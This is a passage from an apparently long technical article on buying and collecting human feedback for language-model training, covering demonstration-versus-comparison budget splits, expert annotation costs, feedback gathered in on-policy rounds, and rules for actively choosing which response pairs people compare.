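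Raghavendra and colleagues did not measure coverage directly, though they could have calculated the probability that the base model assigns to the responses in the pairs. A more decisive test would add pairs in which a worked solution is preferred to a bare answer. If the lack of this contrast causes the cold start, adding those pairs should reduce it without any demonstrations.

The comparison-only runs in mathematics also relied indirectly on 1,000 demonstrations that were used to generate their pairs but not counted in the budget. A developer with no demonstrations would have to sample pairs from the base model. These would include its bare answers but might rarely contain a good solution for people to prefer.

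### Many splits do almost equally well

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on the same four tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They looked for every near-optimal split rather than only the best one. At a tolerance of 10%, a split is near-optimal if it scores at least 90% as well as the best. For most tasks, these splits covered 55 to 75% of the range from no demonstrations to only demonstrations.

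This is compatible with the large savings reported in 2025, because scores rise slowly as data accumulates. Suppose a model gains 2 points each time its budget doubles. A split that scores 4 points below the best one then needs four times as much data to match it, which wastes a lot of annotation. But if the best score is 60, the worse split still scores 56, which is within the 10% tolerance.

A split can fall within the 10% tolerance and still miss most of the benefit of training. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 at the larger budget. A split could therefore meet the threshold of about 2.07 with less than a quarter of that gain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the wide ranges may reflect tasks on which no split helps much.

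Another weakness of their summarisation results is that they scored summaries with a version of ROUGE, the word-overlap measure that Stiennon and colleagues found no better than chance at predicting people's preferences between outputs of policies trained with feedback. Two splits could therefore get similar scores even if people rate their summaries quite differently.

The 2026 results qualify the 2025 advice. With at least 5,000 examples, a developer can often choose between 25% and 50% demonstrations on practical grounds, such as which annotators are available. Using no demonstrations is still a bad idea. It consistently did worse, so Wang and colleagues left it out of their analysis of unequal prices. They also left budgets below 5,000 examples out of their main analysis because the results were noisy, so the case for relying on demonstrations at small budgets still depends on the 2025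 study.

An even split is not always a safe default. On helpfulness with Llama models, it came within 5% of the best result in only 20% of cases and within 10% in 70%. Wang and colleagues recommend testing five splits on a small model and using the middle of the range that works well. In their tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the split chosen this way came within 5% of the larger model's best result 94.3% of the time.

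Testing the splits for a budget of 10,000 examples costs only about two dollars in computing, but trying every split from all demonstrations to all comparisons requires 10,000 of each, twice the annotation budget. The method therefore suits developers who already have the data or can generate it cheaply. A developer buying human labels could run the test on an existing dataset for a similar task, but Wang and colleagues tested transfer between model sizes, not between datasets.

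### The cost of the 5,000-example dataset

Counting examples treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues also considered cost, citing prices for human annotation of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per comparison. At the upper demonstration price, the two datasets that performed about equally well cost as follows.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Total cost |
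|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 25% demonstrations | 1,250 × \$1.00 = \$1,250 | 3,750 × \$0.67 = \$2,513 | \$3,763 |
| 20,000 examples, 75% demonstrations | 15,000 × \$1.00 = \$15,000 | 5,000 × \$0.67 = \$3,350 | \$18,350 |

The smaller dataset costs about a fifth as much as the larger one. It would be cheaper at any prices because it contains fewer demonstrations and fewer comparisons. The saving would range from 25% if demonstrations were free to 92% if comparisons were free. The example shows how expensive a bad split can be, but not how the best split changes with prices.

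The comparison price still looks realistic for ordinary work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70. The demonstration price is less convincing, because it comes from a 2021 paper on building language-processing benchmarks and a dollar buys very little of an expert's time.

### What experts charge and how long they take

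AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median advertised rate of \$90 an hour, as of 4 December 2026, for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. Medians for individual platforms ranged at least from \$37 to \$114. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of \$400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, \$170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to \$120 for software engineers. These are rates offered to workers, and a developer who hires through a platform may pay more.

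The time needed for one comparison varies even more than the hourly rate. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to read each conversation and compare the responses. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers compared pieces of legal work written by a language model, and the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query took about seven minutes.

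At the slow end, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) studied professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review one piece of work. The table uses \$90 an hour for all four cases to isolate the effect of time.

| What the person judges | Time | Cost at \$90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a conversation | 57 seconds | \$1.43 |
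| Two pieces of legal work | 1.92 minutes | \$2.88 |
| Two long answers to a difficult query | 7 minutes | \$10.48 |
| Professional work with files | 109 minutes | \$163.50 |

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated that experts need an average of 404 minutes to produce the work. At median US wages, that prices a demonstration at \$361, compared with \$86 for a review. They note that these wages probably understate what such experienced people would charge. If a comparison costs the same as a review, one demonstration costs as much as 4.2 comparisons. At those prices, the 5,000-example dataset costs about \$774,000 and the 20,000-example dataset about \$5.8 million.

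The gap widens further if comparisons are as quick as the legal ones. Yang and colleagues valued some of their lawyers' time at \$125 an hour. At that rate, a comparison costs \$4, and a demonstration that took 404 minutes would cost \$842, the same as about 210 comparisons. The two datasets would then cost about \$1.1 million and \$12.6 million. This is an extreme case, because the times come from different kinds of work, and many legal documents take less than seven hours to write.

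### How expert prices change the split

High prices make comparisons more attractive, because one demonstration costs as much as several comparisons. But high prices also reduce the number of examples a developer can buy, and demonstrations work best when there are few examples. At the GDPval prices, \$100,000 buys 277 demonstrations or 1,163 comparisons. If the 2025 results carry over, a developer with that budget should probably start with demonstrations.

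With \$500,000, the same developer could buy about 800 demonstrations and 2,400 comparisons. Demonstrations would then make up 25% of the examples but 58% of the cost. A developer has to distinguish the two percentages because the main experiments in both studies split the budget by number of examples, while the analyses of unequal prices split it by cost.

Raghavendra and colleagues simulated demonstrations costing up to ten times as much as comparisons. They concluded that at most prices it is better to buy mainly comparisons after some initial demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tested the same range and found that as demonstrations became more expensive, more splits performed nearly as well as the best one. Neither study tested a ratio close to 210 to 1. Both also changed the prices without changing the examples, so a model in these simulations learns no more from an expensive demonstration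 than from a cheap one. In practice, a model might learn much more from a document that took an expert seven hours than from a short mathematics solution, or the extra hours might go into details that the model doesn't learn.

Experts can also produce demonstrations more cheaply by correcting a model's drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a process in which an expert reviews a draft from GPT-5 and redoes the work if the draft is not good enough. Experts rated GPT-5's work above the human version 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% at \$361 each, the average cost is about \$307, including \$86 for the review and less than a dollar for the model. This process saves only 15%, but the estimate assumes that the expert starts again after every failed draft.

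Many failed drafts may need only small corrections. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) recalculates the time saved under different assumptions about repairs. With GPT-5, the process is 1.12 times as fast as working alone if every failed draft has to be redone, and 3.56 times as fast if repairs take no time. Reviewing alone takes 27% as long as doing the work, so 3.56 is the limit unless reviewing gets faster. In the best case, a demonstration would take little more time than a review, and the original draft and corrected version would also form a comparison without further annotation.

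Quick comparisons may be less cost-effective than they seem. Yang and colleagues' lawyers preferred the version written to be better 66.9% of the time, but that version also tended to be longer. After reversing which version was longer in 300 pairs, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length. Preferring longer legal work isn't necessarily an error, since it may be more thorough, but a reward model trained on such pairs could easily learn to reward length itself.

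When people have to read long responses anyway, asking for more detailed feedback can produce more data for little extra time. In the text-span study, people also marked the passages they liked and disliked, which took only 9% longer than choosing a winner. The researchers turned each disliked passage into an additional pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs per item instead of one. These extra pairs show local faults, so they may add little coverage of entirely different responses. Detailed feedback can also take much longer to collect. When *PERSONAJUDGE* asked people to explain their reasoning aloud after judging, the explanation took about five times as long as the judgement.

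### What the budget studies leave out

Demonstrations can stay useful longer than comparisons. Lambert advises developers to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are training or closely related models, but notes that demonstrations don't have this restriction. Developers can therefore reuse demonstrations to train their next base model. Those who expect to train several models should spread the cost of demonstrations over all of them.

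Some purchased comparisons also go to waste. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about \$500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers often discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. If a quarter of the comparisons were unusable, a price of \$86 per comparison would rise to about \$115 per usable comparison.

The two budget studies leave out these costs, and most of their runs use offline DPO. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples fresh responses from the current policy. But automatic checks or reward models scored those responses, so the experiment doesn't show how many fresh human comparisons a developer should buy.

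The data is also partly synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations and scored the responses used for the comparisons, and the instruction-following data is machine-generated as well. Human annotators may make different errors and cover different behaviour. Both studies trained relatively small models by adjusting a small set of added parameters, and tested them on the kinds of task they were trained on. A developer who wants a model to handle unfamiliar tasks may need a different split.

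The studies also compare numbers of examples without measuring what those examples cover. A thousand demonstrations of one solution method and a thousand that show twenty methods count as the same budget. Two sets of comparisons also count equally even if only one contains the policy's common mistakes. Before buying more of either kind of data, a developer can sample a few hundred responses from the current policy and check how many are good. If hardly any are, more demonstrations are likely to help. Otherwise, comparisons are probably the better purchase.

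## Collecting feedback in rounds on the current policy's behaviour

Feedback covers the behaviour of the policy that people were watching, and this coverage goes out of date as training changes the policy. If a chatbot gave one-paragraph answers when people compared them and now writes whole pages, the old comparisons are a poor guide to which pages are good. Developers can renew the coverage by working in rounds. In each round, they run the latest policy, ask people to label what it does and train on the labels. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that agents trained only on early comparisons performed poorly. Collecting demonstrations in rounds is an older idea.

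### Expert corrections in states the learner reached

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself.
3. The expert labels every state that the learner visited with the action the expert would have taken there.
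4. The learner trains again on all the labels so far, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.

A learner that drifts onto the verge now produces images of the verge, and the expert labels them with the steering that leads back to the road. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy, from any round, that does best on a validation test.

The error bound depends on how easily the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ the learner's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now let the learner perform only the first step and the expert the rest, then let the learner perform the first two steps, and so on. Each extension adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step, so the learner's total cost exceeds the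 expert's by at most

$$uH\varepsilon.$$

With $H = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 3$, the extra cost is at most 3, compared with 100 under the quadratic bound for plain imitation. If one mistake ruins the rest of the task, as when a car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$ and the advantage disappears. DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound, up to a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is not normally true when training a neural network.

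In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get away from one.

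DAgger requires a lot of labelling from the expert. The controller made five decisions a second, so 15 laps of labels on one track correspond to about 50 minutes of steering. The Mario experiment used 100,000 labels, which a planning program supplied. A human expert also has the unnatural task of saying how to steer a car that isn't responding to them. These corrections are probably most useful when the learner, like the linear controller, cannot copy the expert closely. Foster and colleagues proved that for some classes of policy, such corrections cannot improve on the guarantee for plain imitation.

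### The same loop with comparisons

Comparisons make the third step easier because a judge only has to pick the better of two responses. The developer samples pairs of responses from the current policy, people judge them, and the developer trains the policy on the results before sampling the next pairs.

In the earlier example with three responses, the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time, and the best policy gives it 80% of the time. A first round of 500 pairs compares the best response with another about ten times. Suppose it wins six of these, and the other comparisons split evenly. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results and training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises its probability from 1% to 37%. About 233 of the next 500 pairs then compare it with another response, and the coverage ratio falls from 80 to about 2. The typical error in its measured win rate falls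 from 15 percentage points to 3.

But if it wins only four of the ten, the same training cuts its probability to about 0.02%, and the next 500 pairs will probably not contain it. People prefer this response 65% of the time, so it has about a one in ten chance of winning four or fewer. Rounds can therefore magnify an early mistake, so the first round has to be large enough to make such mistakes unlikely.

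### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that sufficiently large rounds improve coverage in this way for linear softmax policies. These policies multiply the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the response and $\theta$ holds their weights. The proof measures coverage by how much the features vary under the best policy compared with the policy that supplies the responses. This measure never exceeds the maximum ratio used so far and can be much smaller.

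Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the policy's weights and the best weights after $k$ rounds, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$. With $n$ comparisons in each round and $A$ for the constants and logarithms, the limit after the next round is

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}.$$

A policy closer to the best one has better coverage, which makes the next limit smaller. $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. In that worst case, with a starting coverage of 1,000 and $A/n$ of 0.0025, the limits shrink as follows.

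| Round | Distance before | Coverage before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

By the fourth round coverage is nearly perfect, and only larger rounds would reduce the error much further. If each round were a fifth as large, the limit after the first round would be 3.54, which is further away than the starting point, so the theorem would guarantee no progress.

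A developer who samples only from the starting policy keeps paying for its poor coverage. The paper proves that for the worst starting policies, no method can avoid this. To bring the distance down to $\varepsilon$, the numbers of comparisons needed, ignoring constants and some logarithms, are

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{in rounds: } \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\},$$

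where $R$ is the starting distance and $C$ the coverage there. With $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the offline method needs 10 million comparisons. A coverage of 1,000 implies that $R$ is at least 3.45, so the two terms for rounds are about 120,000 and 5,800, and the larger one applies. The paper's introduction gives a shorter formula, $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which would come to only 4,600, but it omits the cost of high precision. Rounds therefore save a factor of about 80 here. They do not remove the initial cost, since about $C$ comparisons are necessary before either method learns much.

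These figures show how the two methods scale and are not suitable for planning a budget. The required round size includes a constant of about 2,800 and grows with the number of features. The theorem assumes that the best policy has the linear softmax form, that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and that coverage worsens with distance in a regular way. Real language models change their internal features during training, so the first assumption is at best approximately true.

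The paper also describes a design that needs only two rounds and avoids the dependence on coverage. In each round, half the responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which is calculated in advance so that its responses vary along every feature, including those the policy rarely varies. The number of comparisons grows as $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, so the design suits problems with very poor coverage and few features. To use it on a language model, the developer would need a suitable list of features and would have to solve an optimisation problem for every prompt. The main experiments test ordinary DPO in rounds, not this design.

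In those experiments, a reward model judged the responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, a model with 1.4 billion parameters kept improving over five rounds, while one trained five times on the first round's data levelled off early and then got slightly worse. On general chat, Llama 3 8B started with a win rate of 32% against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised this to 41%, while three rounds raised it to 40%, then 43%, then 45%. But the policy trained in rounds also received new labels in every round, so the experiments do not separate the benefit of fresher responses from that of more labels. Nor do they test the prediction that training in rounds needs fewer comparisons.

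### When fresh responses beat a fixed dataset

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same preference data. The offline policies trained directly on four existing sets of comparisons, with a loss similar to DPO's. The online policies applied the same loss to their own new responses, which were judged by a preference model trained on the same comparisons. Although the online policies received no additional information about human preferences, they reached higher peak quality on all four tasks and generally did better at a given KL divergence.

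Tang and colleagues tested whether broader coverage explained the difference by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs and training a new policy on them. The new policy was trained on the same responses as the online one but usually did little better than the ordinary offline policies. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. It seems that a policy learns most from comparisons between responses it is currently likely to give, and that having good responses somewhere in the dataset is not enough.

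However, shuffled data worked nearly as well as online training on conversations from Chatbot Arena. It also worked about as well on the other tasks with a simpler loss that trains the policy only to imitate the winning response. Larger policies closed much of the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three tasks. Most of the policies had only 770 million parameters, so order may matter less for current models.

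Fresh responses help most when the best behaviour is rare under the reference policy. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards for length. When the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference policy seldom wrote, policies that sampled new responses more often learned faster and did better. When it favoured responses of average length, how often they sampled made little difference, because the coverage ratio was already low and there was little need for fresh responses.

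A policy's own responses can also be the wrong ones to collect feedback on. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models in two rounds of DPO and tried every order of fixed and fresh data. The fixed responses came from a pool of other models, and the same preference model labelled all the data. The table gives length-corrected win rates on the chat test AlpacaEval 2.0.

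| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25% | 8% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 28% | 24% |
| Fixed | Fresh | 41% | 33% |
| Fresh | Fixed | 36% | 22% |
| Fresh | Fresh | 45% | 19% |

Llama 3 had already been trained extensively and did best with fresh responses of its own in both rounds. Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning, and two rounds of its own responses gave the worst result of the four orders. It did best starting with other models' responses and then moving to its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that models need varied responses first and good ones later. A third model, the small Phi-2, hardly improved with any order.

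*InCo-DPO* (2025) gives similar evidence. A base version of Mistral learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own, but instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 did not. Fresh data covers the policy's current behaviour. If the policy rarely gives a good response, people have no good responses to prefer, and the developer has to get them from elsewhere, as in the cold-start problem.

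The task also matters. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared response pairs from the starting policy with pairs from other models, using the same training method and number of pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on its own responses gave win rates 6 to 7 points higher on mathematics and coding but about 3 points lower on creative writing and recommendations. An even mixture gave the best overall result.

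### What developers have reported

Developers have collected human comparisons in rounds for years. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook already mentioned, Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2 and early versions of Anthropic's Claude as models that went through several stages of RLHF. Llama 2, released in 2023, had 14 stages of data collection. Developers use "on-policy" loosely, for data from the current family of models and not only from the latest version.

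Much less is public about current practice. According to Lambert, nobody outside the laboratories knows how the latest models balance human comparisons against those made by AI. As of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The historical examples show that collecting feedback in rounds is workable at scale, but none of them was a controlled test of how often to refresh the data.

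According to the chapter, a developer with a six-week contract of the kind described earlier hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Developers have to book mathematics and coding experts weeks ahead, so they cannot simply postpone collection until a better policy is ready. If training isn't working, a team may have to keep buying comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. Data that doesn't fit into an existing training pipeline often becomes outdated before anyone uses it.

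### Choosing the rounds

**Round size.** Small rounds keep the responses fresh but make each update noisier. The coverage theory suggests large rounds at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller ones between. But developers discard more of the early deliveries, so a sensible compromise is a small pilot to settle the instructions, followed by a large first training round. After each round, about 400 human comparisons between the new policy and the previous one are enough to catch a round that made the policy clearly worse.

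In the theory, the number of rounds grows only as $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, which is about six for the values used earlier. In the Llama 3 chat experiment, the gains shrank quickly, with successive rounds adding about 8, 3 and 2 points.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often a policy needs fresh responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied only the number of training steps between refreshes, when new responses were sampled from the current policy. On mathematics, accuracy was 53.7% with responses from the starting policy alone, 58.9% with a refresh every 100 steps and 58.7% with a refresh at every step. On chat, the win rate was 53% with no refresh, 82% with one every 10 steps and 83% with one at every step. Occasional refreshes were nearly as good as constant ones. But the chat runs lasted up to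 1,500 steps, so a refresh every 10 steps could mean 150 rounds. Only automatic judges can give feedback that often, and the experiment does not show how well six weekly rounds would work.

DAgger keeps every label, while the proof about coverage assumes that each round trains only on its own comparisons. Discarding old comparisons simplifies the mathematics but wastes expensive human work, because an old comparison is usually still correct even if the current policy would no longer write either response. Old comparisons can also cover mistakes that are missing from new data. For example, once a policy stops inventing citations, new pairs contain no invented citations, and a reward model trained only on those pairs might stop penalising them.

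For a reward model, it therefore makes sense to pool all the rounds and check accuracy on the newest pairs. For DPO, the shuffling experiment is a reason to train on the newest pairs last. An even split between old and new pairs is a reasonable first guess, but the evidence is indirect, because the half that stood in for old data in Li and Khashabi's experiment came from other models, not earlier rounds. They also found that keeping only the best 40% of those outside pairs improved the mixture further.

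Each round adds a delay, though labelling itself need not take long. At two minutes each, 2,000 comparisons take 67 hours of work, or an afternoon for 20 people. Booking annotators, checking the quality of the labels and retraining the model take longer. If the policy keeps training in the meantime, the labels will be for an older version's outputs by the time they arrive.

A developer can pause training until the labels arrive, which keeps them current but leaves computers idle. The developer can instead keep training against the existing reward model, with a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves before the next labels arrive. The shuffling experiment suggests that a little staleness is harmless. Tajwar and colleagues found that staleness does more harm when the best behaviour is far from the reference policy, so the delay matters most in the early rounds.

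*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise for cases where repeated human labelling is impractical. Before training starts or resumes, the developer samples one batch of responses from the current policy, has it labelled, and mixes it with existing data. This renews the coverage once, at a time the developer can plan for.

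## Choosing which pairs people should compare

A policy can produce far more pairs of responses than people can judge. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, and the budget may cover only one of them. Developers usually show people two random samples. Active selection instead uses a rule to choose the pair whose comparison should help training most. When the number of comparisons is fixed, the rule determines which behaviour they cover.

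### Measuring what an answer would add

A single reward model gives a score without showing how reliable it is. Many selection rules therefore use several reward models, trained from different random starting points or on different subsets of the comparisons. Let $p_m$ be the probability, according to model $m$, that a person will prefer the first response in a pair, and let $\bar p$ be the average over all $M$ models. The disagreement rule asks about the pair with the largest variance,

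$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used this rule with three reward models and ten times as many candidate pairs as questions. They called the rule a crude approximation.

Expected information gain measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about which reward model is right. In bits, it is

$$h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m), \qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

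The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner already knew which model was right, because people don't always give the same answer.

Some rules use only the first term, the entropy, which needs just one reward model. The entropy can't distinguish a near-tie from ignorance about which response people prefer. If every model predicts that 50% of people will prefer the first response, the entropy is one bit, but the answer would not help to choose between the models. If half the models predict 95% and the other half 5%, the entropy is again one bit, but the answer would give 0.71 bits of information about which half is right.

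### When the most informative answer is useless

Suppose a policy gives four kinds of response to a prompt, A, B, C and D, and four reward models fit the existing comparisons equally well. All four models score A and B above C and D, but they differ in how they rank A against B and C against D.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
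| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Before any question, A and B both have an expected score of 2.5, so the learner's best choice is either one. The last column below shows how much the answer to each question would raise the expected score of the response the learner picks.

| Pair | Disagreement | Information gain | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.053 | 0.16 bits | 0.23 |
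| C and D | 0.205 | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| One from each pair | 0.011 | 0.09 bits | 0.04 |

Disagreement and information gain both select C and D, because the models make confident and opposite predictions about them. But the learner will not choose either response, whatever the answer is. Asking about A and B gives less information but is more useful.

Optimistic exploration compares responses that might be the best. One version, double Thompson sampling, draws a reward model at random and picks the response it scores highest, then keeps drawing models until one scores a different response highest. In the example, it always compares A with B. Another version ranks responses by their average score plus $c$ standard deviations. It also picks A and B when $c$ is below 3. Above 3, C and D rank higher because their larger standard deviations outweigh their lower averages.

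Optimism also helps against overoptimisation. If one of the reward models greatly overrates responses with invented citations, it will give such a response the highest score whenever one is among the candidates. People then judge these responses before training makes them common.

The example understates the value of information gain because it assumes that an answer about C and D gives no evidence about A and B. Real responses share features, so comparing two poor responses can make the scores of good ones more accurate.

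### Spreading questions across features and prompts

A rule that ranks pairs one at a time can fill a whole batch with the same question. If the reward models disagree about apologies, the 64 highest-ranked pairs might all differ in whether they contain one. To avoid this, the developer can describe each question $q$ by a list of features $f(q)$ and repeatedly add the question that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set $Q$ already chosen:

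$$\max_{q}\;\min_{q' \in Q}\;\lVert f(q)-f(q')\rVert.$$

A hybrid rule first keeps the pairs with the most uncertain answers, then spreads its questions among them.

The same idea can improve a fixed dataset. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that adds comparisons for the combination of features that the existing data covers least. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. The matrix $\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ measures how much information the data provides about each combination of features. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, measures this for the least-covered combination, and the upper bound on the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

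For example, suppose that in 990 of 1,000 comparisons the responses differ only in length and in the other 10 only in accuracy, each time by one unit. Then $\lambda$ is 10. Another 20 comparisons with the same mix would raise it to about 10.2. Dividing the 20 equally between length and accuracy would raise it to 20, and using them all for accuracy would raise it to 30. With $d$ features, targeted comparisons can add as much as $d$ times what evenly divided comparisons add to the weakest direction, and Liu and colleagues prove an advantage of up to the same factor. In their experiments, each method started with 20% of the data and then learned for 500 rounds. Targeted comparisons outperformed random ones by about 58%.

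Like the two-round design described earlier, these methods spread questions only over features that somebody has listed.

Most selection rules also take the prompts as given and choose only which responses to compare. If a developer draws 500 prompts at random from the Chatbot Arena comparisons, about 18 will be in German, and most of the smaller languages will average fewer than one. No rule for choosing responses can correct that, so a developer who cares about those languages has to reserve some prompts for them.

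### Results in games and simulated robots

Early evidence for choosing pairs by disagreement was poor. Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with random choice and found that the rule made performance worse in some tasks. When Ibarz and colleagues tried it on Atari games in 2018, it did no better than random choice and slowed down reward model updates, so they chose clips at random.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) obtained better results in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons in simulated robot tasks. Its simulated teachers have human failings: one answers wrongly 10% of the time, another gives too much weight to the end of a clip, and another gives no answer when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.

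The researchers tested the selection rules on a four-legged walking robot, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 questions and ten runs for each rule. Disagreement and entropy both beat random choice. Choosing questions to cover different states did not, and the selection took longer. Two clips can show very different leg positions and still be equally good, so distance between states may be a poor guide to which questions matter.

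Choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy also led to more ties when the teacher could call two clips equal, but the resulting policies were still better. A tie between clips that the reward models had ranked differently is useful evidence. But the test covered only one of the benchmark's four tasks, and training often went badly when teachers gave wrong answers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, allowed only ten questions per task, all about trajectories in a fixed dataset. OPRIDE trains several reward models and uses each to estimate the value $V$ that a good policy could obtain from the states in a trajectory. It then finds the trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for which two models $i$ and $j$ differ most about the gap in value:

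$$\left|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_i(\tau_2)\big)-\big(V_j(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\right|.$$

The aim is to learn about the best policy instead of the whole reward, but the formula alone does not guarantee this. With the scores in the earlier example, it would still select C and D, which have a difference of 6, over A and B, which have a difference of 2. The theoretical version also requires both trajectories to come from policies that could be optimal, which excludes C and D.

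OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30.4 for an earlier method that used disagreement and 57.0 for one based on information gain. These methods also trained the policy differently. A fairer test compared three selection rules on seven tasks, using the same training method for each.

| Task | Random choice | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
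| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average of the other five | 72.8 | 73.9 | 85.4 |

Overall, choosing pairs by disagreement again did no better than choosing them at random. OPRIDE was better on all seven tasks, but two of them account for about two thirds of its total gain. With so few answers, the reward models probably disagree about almost everything, so the size of their disagreement is a poor guide to which comparisons would improve the policy.

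OPRIDE also updates its reward models and value estimates after every answer. That is practical for ten questions but would be slow for thousands.

### Results for language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared rules for choosing pairs using Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Each rule except random choice selected two of 100 responses to a randomly drawn prompt. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro judged the pairs in place of a person. Ten small reward models provided the uncertainty estimates, and the final system picked the response with the highest learned reward out of 100.

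Double Thompson sampling was the most efficient rule. It needed only about 3,000 questions to match the quality that random pairs reached after 30,000. The disagreement rule did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting pairs of poor responses, as in the example with C and D. A rule that favoured high scores from a single reward model also needed many more questions than double Thompson sampling. Because both of these rules selected from 100 candidates, double Thompson sampling's advantage must come largely from its uncertainty estimates.

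Choosing pairs by disagreement worked much better in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). This Google DeepMind study trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated it after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and the algorithm selected the pair on which 100 small reward models disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched standard offline training on 200,000.

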